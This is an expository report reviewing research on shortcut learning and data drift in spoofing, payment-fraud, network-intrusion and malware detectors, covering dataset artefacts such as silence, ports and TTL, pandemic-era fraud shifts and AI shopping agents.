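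Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, propose a way to tell a shortcut from an ordinary distribution shift. They divide the influences on a recording into three. Z is the trace that speech synthesis itself leaves in the sound, C_d is a habit of a particular production process, such as cutting silence, and C_i is an outside effect, such as compression by a phone network. A detector has a shortcut on C_d if two conditions hold:

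1. C_d is associated with the real-or-fake label in the training data.
2. The detector's internal representation still depends on C_d once Z is known.

For the first condition, the researchers compared eleven acoustic measures between real and fake recordings. Measures of non-speech separated the two well in the 2019 data, less well in the 2021 evaluation data, and hardly at all in the evaluation data of the later ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed the silence. For the second, they altered recordings and measured the rise in *detection cost*, a weighted combination of the two kinds of error. The changes included adding four seconds of silence or noise at either end, removing frequency bands and changing the volume.

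A detector trained on the 2019 data with added noise, but without trimming, had a detection cost of only 0.004 on unaltered recordings. Adding silence to the start of the fakes raised it to about 0.26, a more than sixtyfold increase, mainly because the starting cost was so low. A second detector, whose training included trimmed silence and other alterations, went from 0.203 to about 0.30, so it was still worse in absolute terms. It did better than the first when the researchers added the silence to both real and fake recordings, with a cost of about 0.18 compared with 0.26. Compression by an older mobile phone standard, by contrast, raised the two detectors' costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%, as the framework predicts for an ordinary shift.

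Adding ASVspoof 5 training data did not remove the shortcut, because that data had the same silence pattern. Trimming the silence did not always work either. One detector was trained on both datasets with trimming, yet its error score rose from 0.26 to about 0.91 when the researchers added noise to the start of every recording. This result is hard to reconcile with Rubio and colleagues' claim that models trained with trimming no longer depend on silence.

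Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The detectors process about four seconds of audio at a time, so if the researchers added four seconds of padding at the start before cutting the recording to length, they could have pushed most of the speech out of range. This objection applies less to padding at the end, which still raised the first detector's cost from 0.004 to about 0.18.

### From public datasets to private models

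Public data can show that models use an incidental feature when it is available, but not how heavily a particular bank's model depends on it. Banks have real customer identities and longer histories, and they combine the model with rules and human checks. Fraud rates can also differ greatly. The 3.5% rate in the Vesta data is about 220 times the euro-area rate for card payments given earlier.

Some popular datasets are even less informative. In a widely used set of about 300,000 European card payments from 2013, nearly all the columns are unnamed mathematical combinations of the original features, so nobody can tell what most of a model's inputs mean. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a shortcut in PaySim, a simulation of mobile money transfers. One feature compared the change in the sender's balance with the amount of the transfer. With the sender's balance fields included,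 the model had an average precision of 0.998, where 1 is perfect, but that score reflects how the simulator works more than how criminals behave. Deleting the comparison did not remove the shortcut, because a decision-tree model could rebuild it from the balances and the amount, so the researchers had to remove the sender's balance fields too.

Real labels can mislead a model too. Sardine, a fraud prevention company, gives the example of a customer who receives expensive headphones and later claims that the payment was unauthorised. The card, device, billing address and login all match her normal profile. If the merchant records the dispute as ordinary fraud, the model gets an example labelled as fraud in which every technical signal looks genuine. Visa puts such *first-party fraud* at 21% of merchants' chargebacks, which are payments that banks reverse after a dispute.

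Even so, a bank has good reasons to use technical signals. They arrive with the payment, cost little to collect and require no effort from the customer. They are also available for a new customer with no spending history, when the bank has little other information. Jesus and colleagues note that a drop of a few percentage points in a model's performance often means millions in fraud losses. Card networks accept some of the same signals as evidence. Justt's *Integrating Visa CE 3.0 & Mastercard First Party Trust Fraud Protection* says that a merchant contesting a dispute under Mastercard's programme must match at least one device detail, such as a fingerprint or IP address, along with a delivery detail and one further detail. A match with a customer's own past device is usually stronger evidence than a general link between a browser and fraud because it can remain valid when browsers' popularity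 changes, although it still fails when the customer buys a new phone.

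## What happens to fraud detectors when technology, customers or criminals change?

A new phone changes the data for one customer's account, while a redesigned form, a pandemic or the introduction of chip cards changes it for almost everybody. Published measurements of fraud detectors after such changes range from no detectable loss of accuracy to near-total failure.

### A new form field

SentiLink, which scores applications for fraud on behalf of other businesses, has published its own account of three changes. The first was to one client's application form. According to Fantes (2026), in *Something Went Bump in the Data*, more than half of this client's applications used to arrive without an email address. By June 2025 the client had changed its form, and almost every application included one. SentiLink's model then gave more scores in the uncertain middle of its range, roughly 200 to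 700. The amount of fraud caught and the false positive rate were still fine, so the company kept the model and changed only the baseline for its weekly monitoring. Fantes gives no figures for fraud caught or false positives, and fraud in the newest applications has had the least time to surface.

The same change could have made a different model much worse at detecting fraud. If scripts had usually skipped the optional email field, a blank field would have been a useful sign of fraud. Once the form required an address, the scripts would have supplied one and that sign would have disappeared.

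In another of SentiLink's cases, new data sources improved the inputs and, over six months, moved many unclear applications into the low-risk score range below 200. A shift in a model's inputs or scores therefore does not prove that the model has got worse.

Companies also change the data by updating their own systems. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) gives the example of a shop with one fraud model at login and another at payment. Updating the login model changes which fraudsters reach the payment page, so the payment model receives a different mix of cases even if customers and criminals behave as before.

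Payment standards can make browser details more important to fraud detection. 3-D Secure 2 is a protocol that card issuers use to check who is making an online payment. According to *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* (2020), it uses details of the browser's configuration to let lower-risk payments through without a challenge, which is an extra identity check. A privacy update that hid those details could lead issuers to challenge honest customers more often.

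### The pandemic in a French bank's data

During the pandemic, many people changed how they shopped online, so a purchase that was once unusual for a cardholder could become routine. In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) studied online card payments from a major French bank. For each of two countries, they trained LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, on three quarters of the 2018 payments, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on payments from 2020.

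The researchers set the threshold so that the number of alerts equalled the number of real frauds, which makes precision and recall the same. In country A, both fell from 21.5% in 2018 to 0.7% in 2020, so the number of real frauds per 1,000 alerts fell from about 215 to seven. In country B, both fell from 17.2% to 0.5%.

A lower base rate of fraud could explain part of this fall, and the bank kept its fraud rate confidential. But the model also became much worse at ranking payments. In country A, its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment, fell from 0.900 to 0.665. Guessing gives 0.5, and the base rate does not affect AUROC.

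It is harder to say how much of this the pandemic caused. The data combines two independent datasets, one for 2018–2019 and one for 2020–2021, so differences in how the bank prepared them could look like changes in behaviour. Fraudsters also had up to two years to change their methods. The study compares only 2018 and 2020. A test on 2019 payments, which come from the same dataset as the training data, would have helped separate these causes.

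Thimonier and colleagues also tested eight anomaly detectors, which learned only from genuine payments. In principle, such detectors should cope with new kinds of fraud as long as genuine payments stay the same. Some did hold steady, such as ECOD, whose AUROC in country A was 0.62 in both years. But ECOD was weak to begin with, and LightGBM ranked payments better than all eight even after its own performance collapsed.

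### How much accuracy do models lose over time?

Over shorter periods the losses are usually smaller. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Fraud Detection via Test-Time Retrieval-Based Representation Enrichment*, used data from a Chinese mobile payment platform. The only input to their models was the customer's taps in the app during the 24 hours before a payment. They trained a Transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, on data up to September 2022, and its AUROC fell by about 0.03 between October and February. Performance dipped in January, around the Chinese New Year, and then partly recovered. The researchers suspect holiday scams caused the dip, although ordinary customers also behave differently during a holiday.

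In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), the average precision of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on data from a later period. Illicit transactions were also rarer in the later period, which by itself would lower average precision. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common illicit transactions are, also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853.

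By contrast, Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, found no significant decline in a random forest trained on the first 60% of payments from the Vesta contest and tested on four later windows, although more than half of the features had shifted in every window. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, also found shifts in 190 of 428 Vesta features without a consistent loss of accuracy. The data covers only 182 days, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes its natural drift as minimal. The contest's labelling rule may also have helped, because a model that recognises an account already linked to fraud can keep using that link for months.

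The average precision of Ozechi's second model, an anomaly detector called an isolation forest, fell by 46% between the first and last windows. The model's age explains little of this fall, because isolation forests trained on the later windows declined by 45% to 49% across the same four windows. The later frauds were harder for this kind of detector to find.

In *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025), a model trained once did as well on average as models retrained before each test, though its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell slightly in the last two batches. The data came from risk assessments and had two classes of almost equal size, unlike payment data, where fraud is rare.

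| Study and model | Training data | Result on earlier or comparison data | Result on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thimonier and colleagues, LightGBM, country A | 2018 | AUROC 0.900 (2018) | 0.665 (2020) |
| Thimonier and colleagues, LightGBM, country B | 2018 | AUROC 0.935 (2018) | 0.755 (2020) |
| Qiao and colleagues, Transformer | September 2022 | AUROC 0.831 (October 2022) | 0.799 (February 2023) |
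| *Leakage Safe Graph Features*, random forest | Earlier time steps | AUROC 0.977 (validation) | 0.853 |
| Ozechi, random forest | First 60% of Vesta payments | AUROC in the training period | Between 0.027 higher and 0.004 lower |
| *Tree Boosting Methods*, boosted trees | First 10,000 cases | F1 0.87 with regular retraining | 0.87 without retraining |

These results do not give a rate of decay that a bank could apply to its own model. Researchers who study drift also need data in which drift does harm, so the published cases may overstate how common harmful drift is. Dasari screened five datasets for a study of retraining and rejected three. One of these was Vesta, which was rejected because the changes in its features did not consistently hurt the model.

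### Where fraud moves when one route closes

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copying much harder. A stolen card number may still work online, though, so criminals have a reason to move there.

US figures from 2015 and 2016 fit this explanation. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud*, a set of slides from the Federal Reserve Payments Study, shows that chip payments grew from 2% to 19% of in-person card payments between those years. In-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 spent, while remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. A fraud model trained in 2014 would have underestimated the risk of the average online order two years later.

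Debit cards did not follow the same pattern. The Kansas City Fed (2025), part of the US central bank, found no significant rise in the rate of remote fraud on ordinary debit cards straight after the switch to chips. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the counterfeit rate had not fallen, at least on networks that authorise and settle a payment in separate messages. The Kansas City Fed suggests that criminals could still use the magnetic stripe, so they had less incentive to move to remote fraud. In many other countries, where in-person fraud did become much harder, remote fraud rose significantly soon after chips arrived.

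Strong customer authentication made it harder to use stolen card numbers and passwords, but it does not stop the scams described earlier, in which customers approve the payments themselves. According to the EBA, payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the same report says fraud rose 24% for credit transfers and 4% for cards. These totals cannot show that the same criminals switched methods. The overall fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments, so much of the increase reflects a larger volume of payments.

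Payment Expert (2025) reports that authenticated credit transfers can have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks authenticate large or risky transfers more consistently. A fraud detection model could therefore learn to treat successful authentication as a sign of fraud, even though authentication prevents some fraud. If banks began authenticating every transfer, that correlation would vanish.

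SentiLink's remaining case involves criminals imitating a trusted signal. In autumn 2025, one client received a wave of applications that combined new email addresses with old phone numbers. An old number usually belongs to a real person with a settled life, but Fantes says attackers buy such numbers from lists. At the same time, a group of applications that would normally have scored above 700 scored around 500 to 600. Fantes interprets the two patterns together as a bot attack but does not say how many of the applications proved fraudulent.

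### Shopping agents

An AI shopping agent is software that can search for products, compare them and pay on a customer's behalf. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) measured how seven AI browsing agents used a test website, with 1,000 trials for each agent, and compared them with 56 students.

Three agents usually pasted text into fields instead of typing it. Those that typed did so far faster than any person, with an average of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. Agents also jumped to buttons without moving the pointer across the screen and scrolled in sudden steps. A fraud detector that has learned to associate these patterns with criminal scripts may now decline an honest customer who uses an agent to buy groceries.

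The device signals a shop receives depend on where the agent runs. An agent in the customer's own browser may keep her usual device and home connection. When the agent runs in the cloud, the shop sees the provider's computer instead. Manus, for example, appeared as the same type of Linux machine in nearly 97% of trials. The provider's computer doesn't match the customer's past devices, and a system that counts identities per device could mistake thousands of honest customers for one fraudster with thousands of accounts.

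Some purchases will involve no web page. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, through which an agent and a seller's software exchange checkout details directly. These purchases produce no typing, scrolling or page visits for a fraud detector to measure.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the agents apart from each other and from people. Its F1 score was 0.82 with browser details alone and above 0.99 with behaviour. But the test data came from a random split of the same trials, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would recognise next year's agents. One agent, Claude for Chrome, already switched from filling fields directly to pressing keys when instructed to type. Recognising an agent also does not show whether it is working for a customer or a thief.

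Identification schemes are meant to supply some of the missing information. With Web Bot Auth, an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, and the website uses the agent operator's public key to check who sent them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies this approach to shopping, while Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them their own payment tokens, which stand in for the card number. A merchant that receives valid credentials can check the agent's identity and the customer's permission instead of looking for human mouse movements. But Wang and colleagues point out that self-identification is voluntary. A criminal's agent can leave out the signature, and an honest agent will lack one if its developer has not adopted the scheme.

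Verifying a seller's identity also does not ensure that a transaction is fair. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes sellers with the right web domain and payment address who deliver a real service but overcharge the agent. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The median payment in their settlement data was $0.007, and having a person review one would cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much. Such small payments make it hard to justify the human investigators that card fraud teams rely on.

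The evidence that AI agents behave differently from people comes from controlled tests. So far, there are only forecasts of how many honest purchases fraud systems will wrongly decline as agents become more common.

### When the model changes the fraud

Criminals respond to the detector itself. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* argues that a blocked fraudster is likely to modify the attack until it works, which causes almost constant concept drift. Researchers call the general phenomenon *performative prediction*: using a model changes the data it will meet. If D(f) is the distribution of payments once model f is in use, the bank wants a model with a low

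expected loss = average of loss(f(x), y) over payments drawn from D(f)

Ordinary retraining instead chooses the new model using payments drawn from D(old model). Once the new model goes live, the fraudsters adjust again.

Suppose a gang sends 80% of its fraudulent payments through a shop's website and 20% through its app, and the model blocks whichever route had more fraud in the training data. The model blocks the website and catches 80% of the fraud. After m weeks the gang reverses the split, and recall drops to 20%. The bank needs another d weeks to confirm the new frauds, retrain the model and put it into use. If this cycle repeats,

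average recall = (80m + 20d) / (m + d) per cent

If the gang needs four weeks to adapt and the bank needs one, average recall is 68%. If the bank needs twelve weeks, average recall is 35%. In both cases, each new model would catch 80% of the fraud in a test on the data used to design it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives a label delay of 30 to 180 days for the Vesta data, so twelve weeks is not an extreme assumption.

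Retraining also reopens the old route to the gang. After the gang moves to the app, little fraud remains on the website, so the retrained model stops blocking that route. The bank could block both routes, but would then turn away honest customers on both. The bank also cannot easily tell whether the gang is still trying the website, because a declined payment never leads to a dispute.

### When is rapid retraining enough?

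Retraining works best when customers have changed for reasons unrelated to the model and reliable labels arrive quickly. A new form field or a lasting move to online shopping may meet both conditions. But there is little direct evidence from fraud data. Thimonier and colleagues recommend retraining LightGBM after a shift, but they did not test a version trained on 2020 payments. In Ozechi's experiment, retraining improved the isolation forest's average precision by only 1% to 9%.

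Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining when errors rose or a statistical test detected drift. The data came from network intrusions, loan defaults and a simulation. For models that were not updated between retrainings, the fixed schedule did better after sudden or gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy in the simulation. Retraining in response to errors or drift did better only when conditions switched back and forth. That resembles the gang's behaviour, but Dasari's switches followed a timetable and did not respond to the model. The models also received the correct label immediately after every prediction, which a fraud team cannot count on.

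Qiao and colleagues tried to avoid waiting for labels. Their method compares each payment with similar recent ones, labelled or not. It raised the Transformer's AUROC on February data from 0.799 to 0.823, but only to 0.803 when the comparison payments came from the old training data, so recent data provided most of the benefit. A live system might gain less, because the experiment drew on the whole test month, including payments made after the one being scored.

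Updating a model more often cannot make up for missing information. When a scammer tricks a customer into approving a payment herself, every technical signal can look normal. The bank then needs other information, such as reports from other victims who paid the same account.

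## What do network intrusion and malware detectors learn instead of attacks?

Fraud researchers can start from records of real payments, but real network traffic is harder to get. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) explain in *AI/ML for Network Security* that it contains private communications and confidential company details, and that labelling it takes expert knowledge. Public datasets therefore often come from staged attacks on small test networks. Detectors trained on these datasets often score above 99%, but some have mainly learned to recognise the test network.

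### How researchers stage an attack

To make a typical dataset, researchers connect a group of computers and give each a role, such as attacker, victim or ordinary user. Scripts on the users' machines browse the web and send email. At scheduled times, the attacking machines run standard hacking tools. Software records the packets, the small units in which computers send data, and groups them into *flows*. Each flow summarises one connection, with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent.

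In intrusion datasets, a flow's label usually depends on which machines took part and when, according to *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2022). A model can therefore predict the label from any input that identifies the machine or the time. Most machines keep one role throughout, so a model that sees only the sender's IP address often gets a perfect score. A model that sees only the time of each flow would be expected to reach about 70% accuracy on one dataset and at least 85% on the others that record it.

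Even the source port, a number that the sender's operating system assigns at random, gave 60% to more than 90% accuracy. On one researcher's computers, Linux used source ports between 32768 and 60999, while Windows used 1025 to 65535. If all the attackers ran Linux and all the victims ran Windows, a source port below 32768 would rule out an attacker.

Another clue is a packet's *time-to-live* (TTL), a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) explains that Linux usually starts it at 64 and Windows at 128, and that each router subtracts one. A packet from a Linux attacker three routers away would arrive with a TTL of 61, while one from a Windows computer on the same local network would still have 128. TTL depends on the sender's operating system and distance, not on the sender's intent, and an attacker could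 just as well use Windows.

### What destination port alone can predict

The *destination port* is a number that directs traffic to a service on the receiving computer, such as 80 for ordinary web pages or 22 for remote login. Researchers usually delete IP addresses before training but often keep this port, reasoning that some attacks target one service. To test how well the port alone identifies attacks, D'hooge and colleagues trained a small random forest on each of ten datasets, with no other input. They used equal numbers of attack and harmless flows, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

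| Dataset | Accuracy with destination port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| NSL-KDD (service name instead of port) | 90.0% with a random split, 75.4% with the supplied split |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% |

The differences mostly reflect how the researchers simulated ordinary users. A port scan tries many ports to find out which services a machine offers. The simulated users visit only a few, so scans are easy to tell apart from normal traffic. An attack that floods a web server, however, uses the same port as ordinary browsing. In ISCX-IDS2012, port alone identified password-guessing attacks with 100% accuracy, but one set of flooding attacks with only 58%.

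NSL-KDD also shows how a random split can hide the problem. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower on the dataset's separate test set, which apparently contains attacks on different services.

Destination port alone would still make a poor detector. On CIC-IDS2017, the port model caught 99.1% of attacks but also flagged about 15% of harmless flows. If one flow in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of the model's alerts would be correct.

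Destination port can inflate a model's scores even when the model also uses other inputs. D'hooge and colleagues list 29 published papers whose models used destination port or similar details, some of them cited more than 100 times. They searched specifically for such papers, so the list doesn't show how common the problem is in the field. It also doesn't show how far each score would fall without the port, since other features may carry the same information. They still consider the scores almost certainly too optimistic and want reviewers to send such papers back for retesting.

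Keeping the port as a feature has some merit, because an attack on a remote login service has to reach the port where that service listens. But the mix of ports in these datasets is arbitrary, and the port becomes a shortcut unless a dataset's creators put the same proportion of attacks on every port, which makes the feature useless.

### Fitting a small tree to a large model

Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called Trustee to find out what a finished model has learned. It imitates the model with a decision tree that a person can read, and it needs only the model's predictions and some data. It works as follows:

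1. Run the model on its training data and record its answers, right or wrong.
2. Draw a random sample, such as 30% of the cases, and fit a decision tree that predicts the model's answers.
3. Find cases where the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's answers, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps 50 times, and keep the tree that agrees with the model best.
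5. Cut this tree down to the few branches that cover the most cases.
6. Repeat the whole process, perhaps ten times, and choose the tree that agrees best with the others.

An expert then checks whether the branches make sense as descriptions of an attack. *Fidelity* measures how closely the tree's predictions match the model's, with 1 as a perfect match. Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models and report a fidelity of 0.99 or 1.00 for each. A tree that faithful can be too big to read; one had 899 nodes before they trimmed it.

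The smallest tree came from a neural network that detects whether traffic is passing through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic and sends it through another computer. The neural network reads the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The tree has three yes-or-no tests and reproduced all of the neural network's decisions on the test data.

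The shortcut came from a difference in how the sessions were recorded. Every ordinary session began with an Ethernet header, which carries local network addresses, but about 90% of the VPN sessions had none, so all their later bytes were in different positions. Byte 49 held a protocol number in most VPN sessions and part of a machine's hardware address in ordinary ones.

Jacobs and colleagues then altered the VPN sessions to match ordinary ones at the three byte positions used in the tree. The network's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could use other clues nearby. The score fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398, little better than chance, when they altered the first 128 bytes. Some of that last drop may come from losing legitimate information in the headers. Fidelity is also a limited check on the tree, which had matched every decision the network made without capturing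 everything the network could use.

The same thing probably happened with Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in widely used encryption software. The attacker sends a short message that claims to be long, and the server fills out its reply with data from its memory. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 had detected it perfectly. The first branch of its tree used the size of the server's largest packet, which is a genuine symptom of the attack. But the attackers in the dataset had also kept their connections open between messages, which made the timing features unusual.

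Jacobs and colleagues produced 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection after the server replied. The forest detected none of them. The server's packets were about as large as before, so the first branch of the trimmed tree should have caught the new attacks. The forest seems to have depended on the long connections more than that tree suggested.

A third model, nPrintML, uses 4,480 individual bits of the packet headers as features. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017, and the top branches of its tree used TTL. All the attacks in that dataset came from outside the network, while the harmless traffic came from inside. The researchers removed the TTL bits and other prominent features step by step, retraining the model as they went. It still scored 0.990 when only one field of optional connection settings remained.

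They also tested the original nPrintML model on traffic recorded over about 12 hours at their university campus, using alerts from Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detection system, as labels. The test set had roughly 1,350 flows of each type.

| Type of traffic | Recall in the campus test | Precision in the campus test |
|---|---|---|
| No Suricata alert | 80.6% | 65.3% |
| Flooding attack | 0% | 0% |
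| Port scan | 14.3% | 12.0% |

The model had learned to recognise port scans by the absence of a second packet. On campus, most scanners sent a second packet to close the connection, so the rule failed. The labels are imperfect because any attack Suricata missed counts as harmless, but that can't explain why the model found none of the floods Suricata did detect.

The fourth model, Kitsune, is an anomaly detector that gives unusual traffic a high score. Its test recording included Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. A three-branch tree with a fidelity of 0.94 showed that Kitsune relied mainly on packet rate. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack's packets out over time, Kitsune's scores for the attack fell into the range for harmless traffic.

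A much simpler method could exploit the same clue. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged counts far outside the normal range. This did about as well as Kitsune overall and better at low false positive rates, although Kitsune uses 115 features and a collection of neural networks. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors that monitor activity inside a computer. An allowlist that checks only for unfamiliar names had the best F1 score on all four datasets.

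### What happens when researchers remove the clues?

Deleting one suspicious feature may have no effect. Atif and Ali trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on data from one test network and tested it on data from another. With port numbers already excluded, they removed nine more features in three stages.

| Features removed | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.049 |
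| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| TTL, packet lengths, and connection flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 |

These three models would have been indistinguishable in an ordinary test on the first network. The second round of deletions slightly worsened the result on the other network, perhaps because the packet lengths had also contained some useful information.

Half the test cases were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.67, which makes the final score less impressive than it looks. The published F1 score and recall imply that the best model flagged roughly 27% of harmless flows. Atif and Ali also used results from the second network to choose which features to drop, which may have inflated the score. The two datasets also contain almost entirely different attacks, so shortcuts may not explain all of the earlier failure.

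How well a detector works without identifying features depends on the attack. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested four models that used only behavioural features. Its LightGBM model caught more than 99.9% of flooding attacks but only 36% of attacks in which one machine impersonates another on the local network. None of the four caught any case of an infected machine contacting its controller through domain name lookups.

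Encrypted traffic makes shortcuts more tempting because a model cannot read the content and has to rely on headers, sizes and timing. In January 2026, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, proposed a way to screen this data before training a model. They measured how strongly each packet field was associated with the label in 19 public datasets, using *adjusted mutual information*:

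AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I is the information that field X gives about label Y, E[I] is the information expected by chance, and H measures how uncertain X or Y is on its own. A score near 0 means no more association than chance, and 1 means the field and the label match perfectly. Useful features can score high as well as shortcuts, so a person still has to judge the top-ranked fields. IP addresses and ports ranked high in all three kinds of task: classifying VPN traffic, malware traffic and encrypted apps.

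Wang and colleagues then randomised suspect fields in six of the datasets. Most of these tasks involve identifying a particular app or malware family rather than separating attacks from harmless traffic. The table gives the accuracy of NetMamba, a neural network that reads raw packet bytes.

| Dataset | Full data | Random addresses and ports | Random TTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
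| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 88.5% | 78.2% | 86.9% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 96.2% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 25.5% | 36.1% |

Randomising addresses and ports lowered accuracy on every dataset, though by less than one percentage point on two of them. Hiding the names of the servers that users visited sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, although Wang and colleagues describe the loss as consistent. Each of these tests used a single dataset, and Atif and Ali's results suggest that a small loss within one dataset is weak evidence of how a model would perform on another network.

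Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 2.36 for the TCP window size, which is the amount of data a computer will accept at once, but only 0.06 for the length of the data. A model that learned to identify apps by window size could therefore fail when a customer's connection gets slower.

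### Attacks left out of training

A detector must also handle attacks missing from its training data. In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) tested classifiers on unseen attacks, using two methods in two settings that examined the effect of the number of features. They conclude that near-perfect scores create an illusion of effectiveness, because those scores mean much less when new attacks appear.

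*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested LightGBM and a random forest on two attack families left out of their CIC-IDS2017 training data. Neither model detected any of the 159 attack flows, but their weighted F1 scores stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless. LightGBM ranked the attacks somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.755, so a lower threshold might have caught some. The test was small, and 157 of the 159 attack flows came from a single family.

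Another common test is to make small deliberate changes to familiar attacks and see whether a model still detects them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compared detection of these altered attacks with detection of attack families absent from training. It used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and set each model's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows. The models detected the altered attacks much better than the new families, even under the worst of the small changes. The gap was 23.5 percentage points for a random forest, 59.5 for XGBoost, and 65.0 and 71.8 for two neural networks. A model that detects altered versions of familiar attacks may therefore still miss new ones. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) found the same weakness in industrial detectors, which largely missed attacks left out of training.

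### App stores and dates in malware data

Malware detectors can learn similar shortcuts from the way researchers collect samples. Arp and colleagues studied AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of its harmless apps came from Google Play, while most of the malicious ones came from Chinese app stores. A detector could score well by identifying which store an app came from.

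In one test, researchers combined 10,000 harmless Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for a detector using one published set of features, and from 88.3% to 73.4% for a detector using another set. The first detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com.

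Mixing apps from different years causes another problem. Malware authors release many variants of the same program, so a random split can put later variants in the training data and earlier ones in the test data. The detector then appears to predict attacks when it was trained on their successors. If the malicious apps are also older than the harmless ones, the detector can learn to recognise old software instead of malware. TESSERACT, a 2019 framework for evaluating malware detectors, addressed this by requiring out-of-time tests, in which the test apps are newer than the training apps.

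Suppose a detector catches 95% of samples from malware families it has seen and 40% from new ones. If a random split puts samples from almost every family in the training data, measured recall will be close to 95%. If half the malware a year later comes from new families, real recall will be 67.5%, even though the detector still catches 95% of samples from the old ones.

Network researchers can rarely do the same kind of test, because their datasets usually cover a few weeks at most. But one experiment, described by Atif and Ali, suggests how large the effect can be. In 2024, Bui, Boffa and colleagues tested BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify network attacks. Its weighted accuracy was 98% with an ordinary split of the data but 79% when they split the data by time to test it on new attacks.

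### How common are these mistakes?

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers published in the past decade at the four leading computer security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of papers, and counts only papers where a mistake was fully present.

| Mistake | Papers, out of 30 |
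|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | 18 |
| Training on information unavailable in practice | 17 |
| Testing only in the laboratory | 14 |
| Unsuitable performance measures | 10 |
| Spurious correlations | 6 |
| Weak or missing simple baselines | 6 |
| Ignoring attacks on the model itself | 5 |
| Inaccurate labels | 3 |
| Tuning the model on test data | 3 |
| Ignoring how rare attacks are | 3 |

Every paper made three or more of these mistakes, at least in part. Counting partial cases, unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers and training on unavailable information affected 73%. The figure for spurious correlations may be too low, because some papers didn't try to explain their models' decisions, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether those models relied on such correlations.

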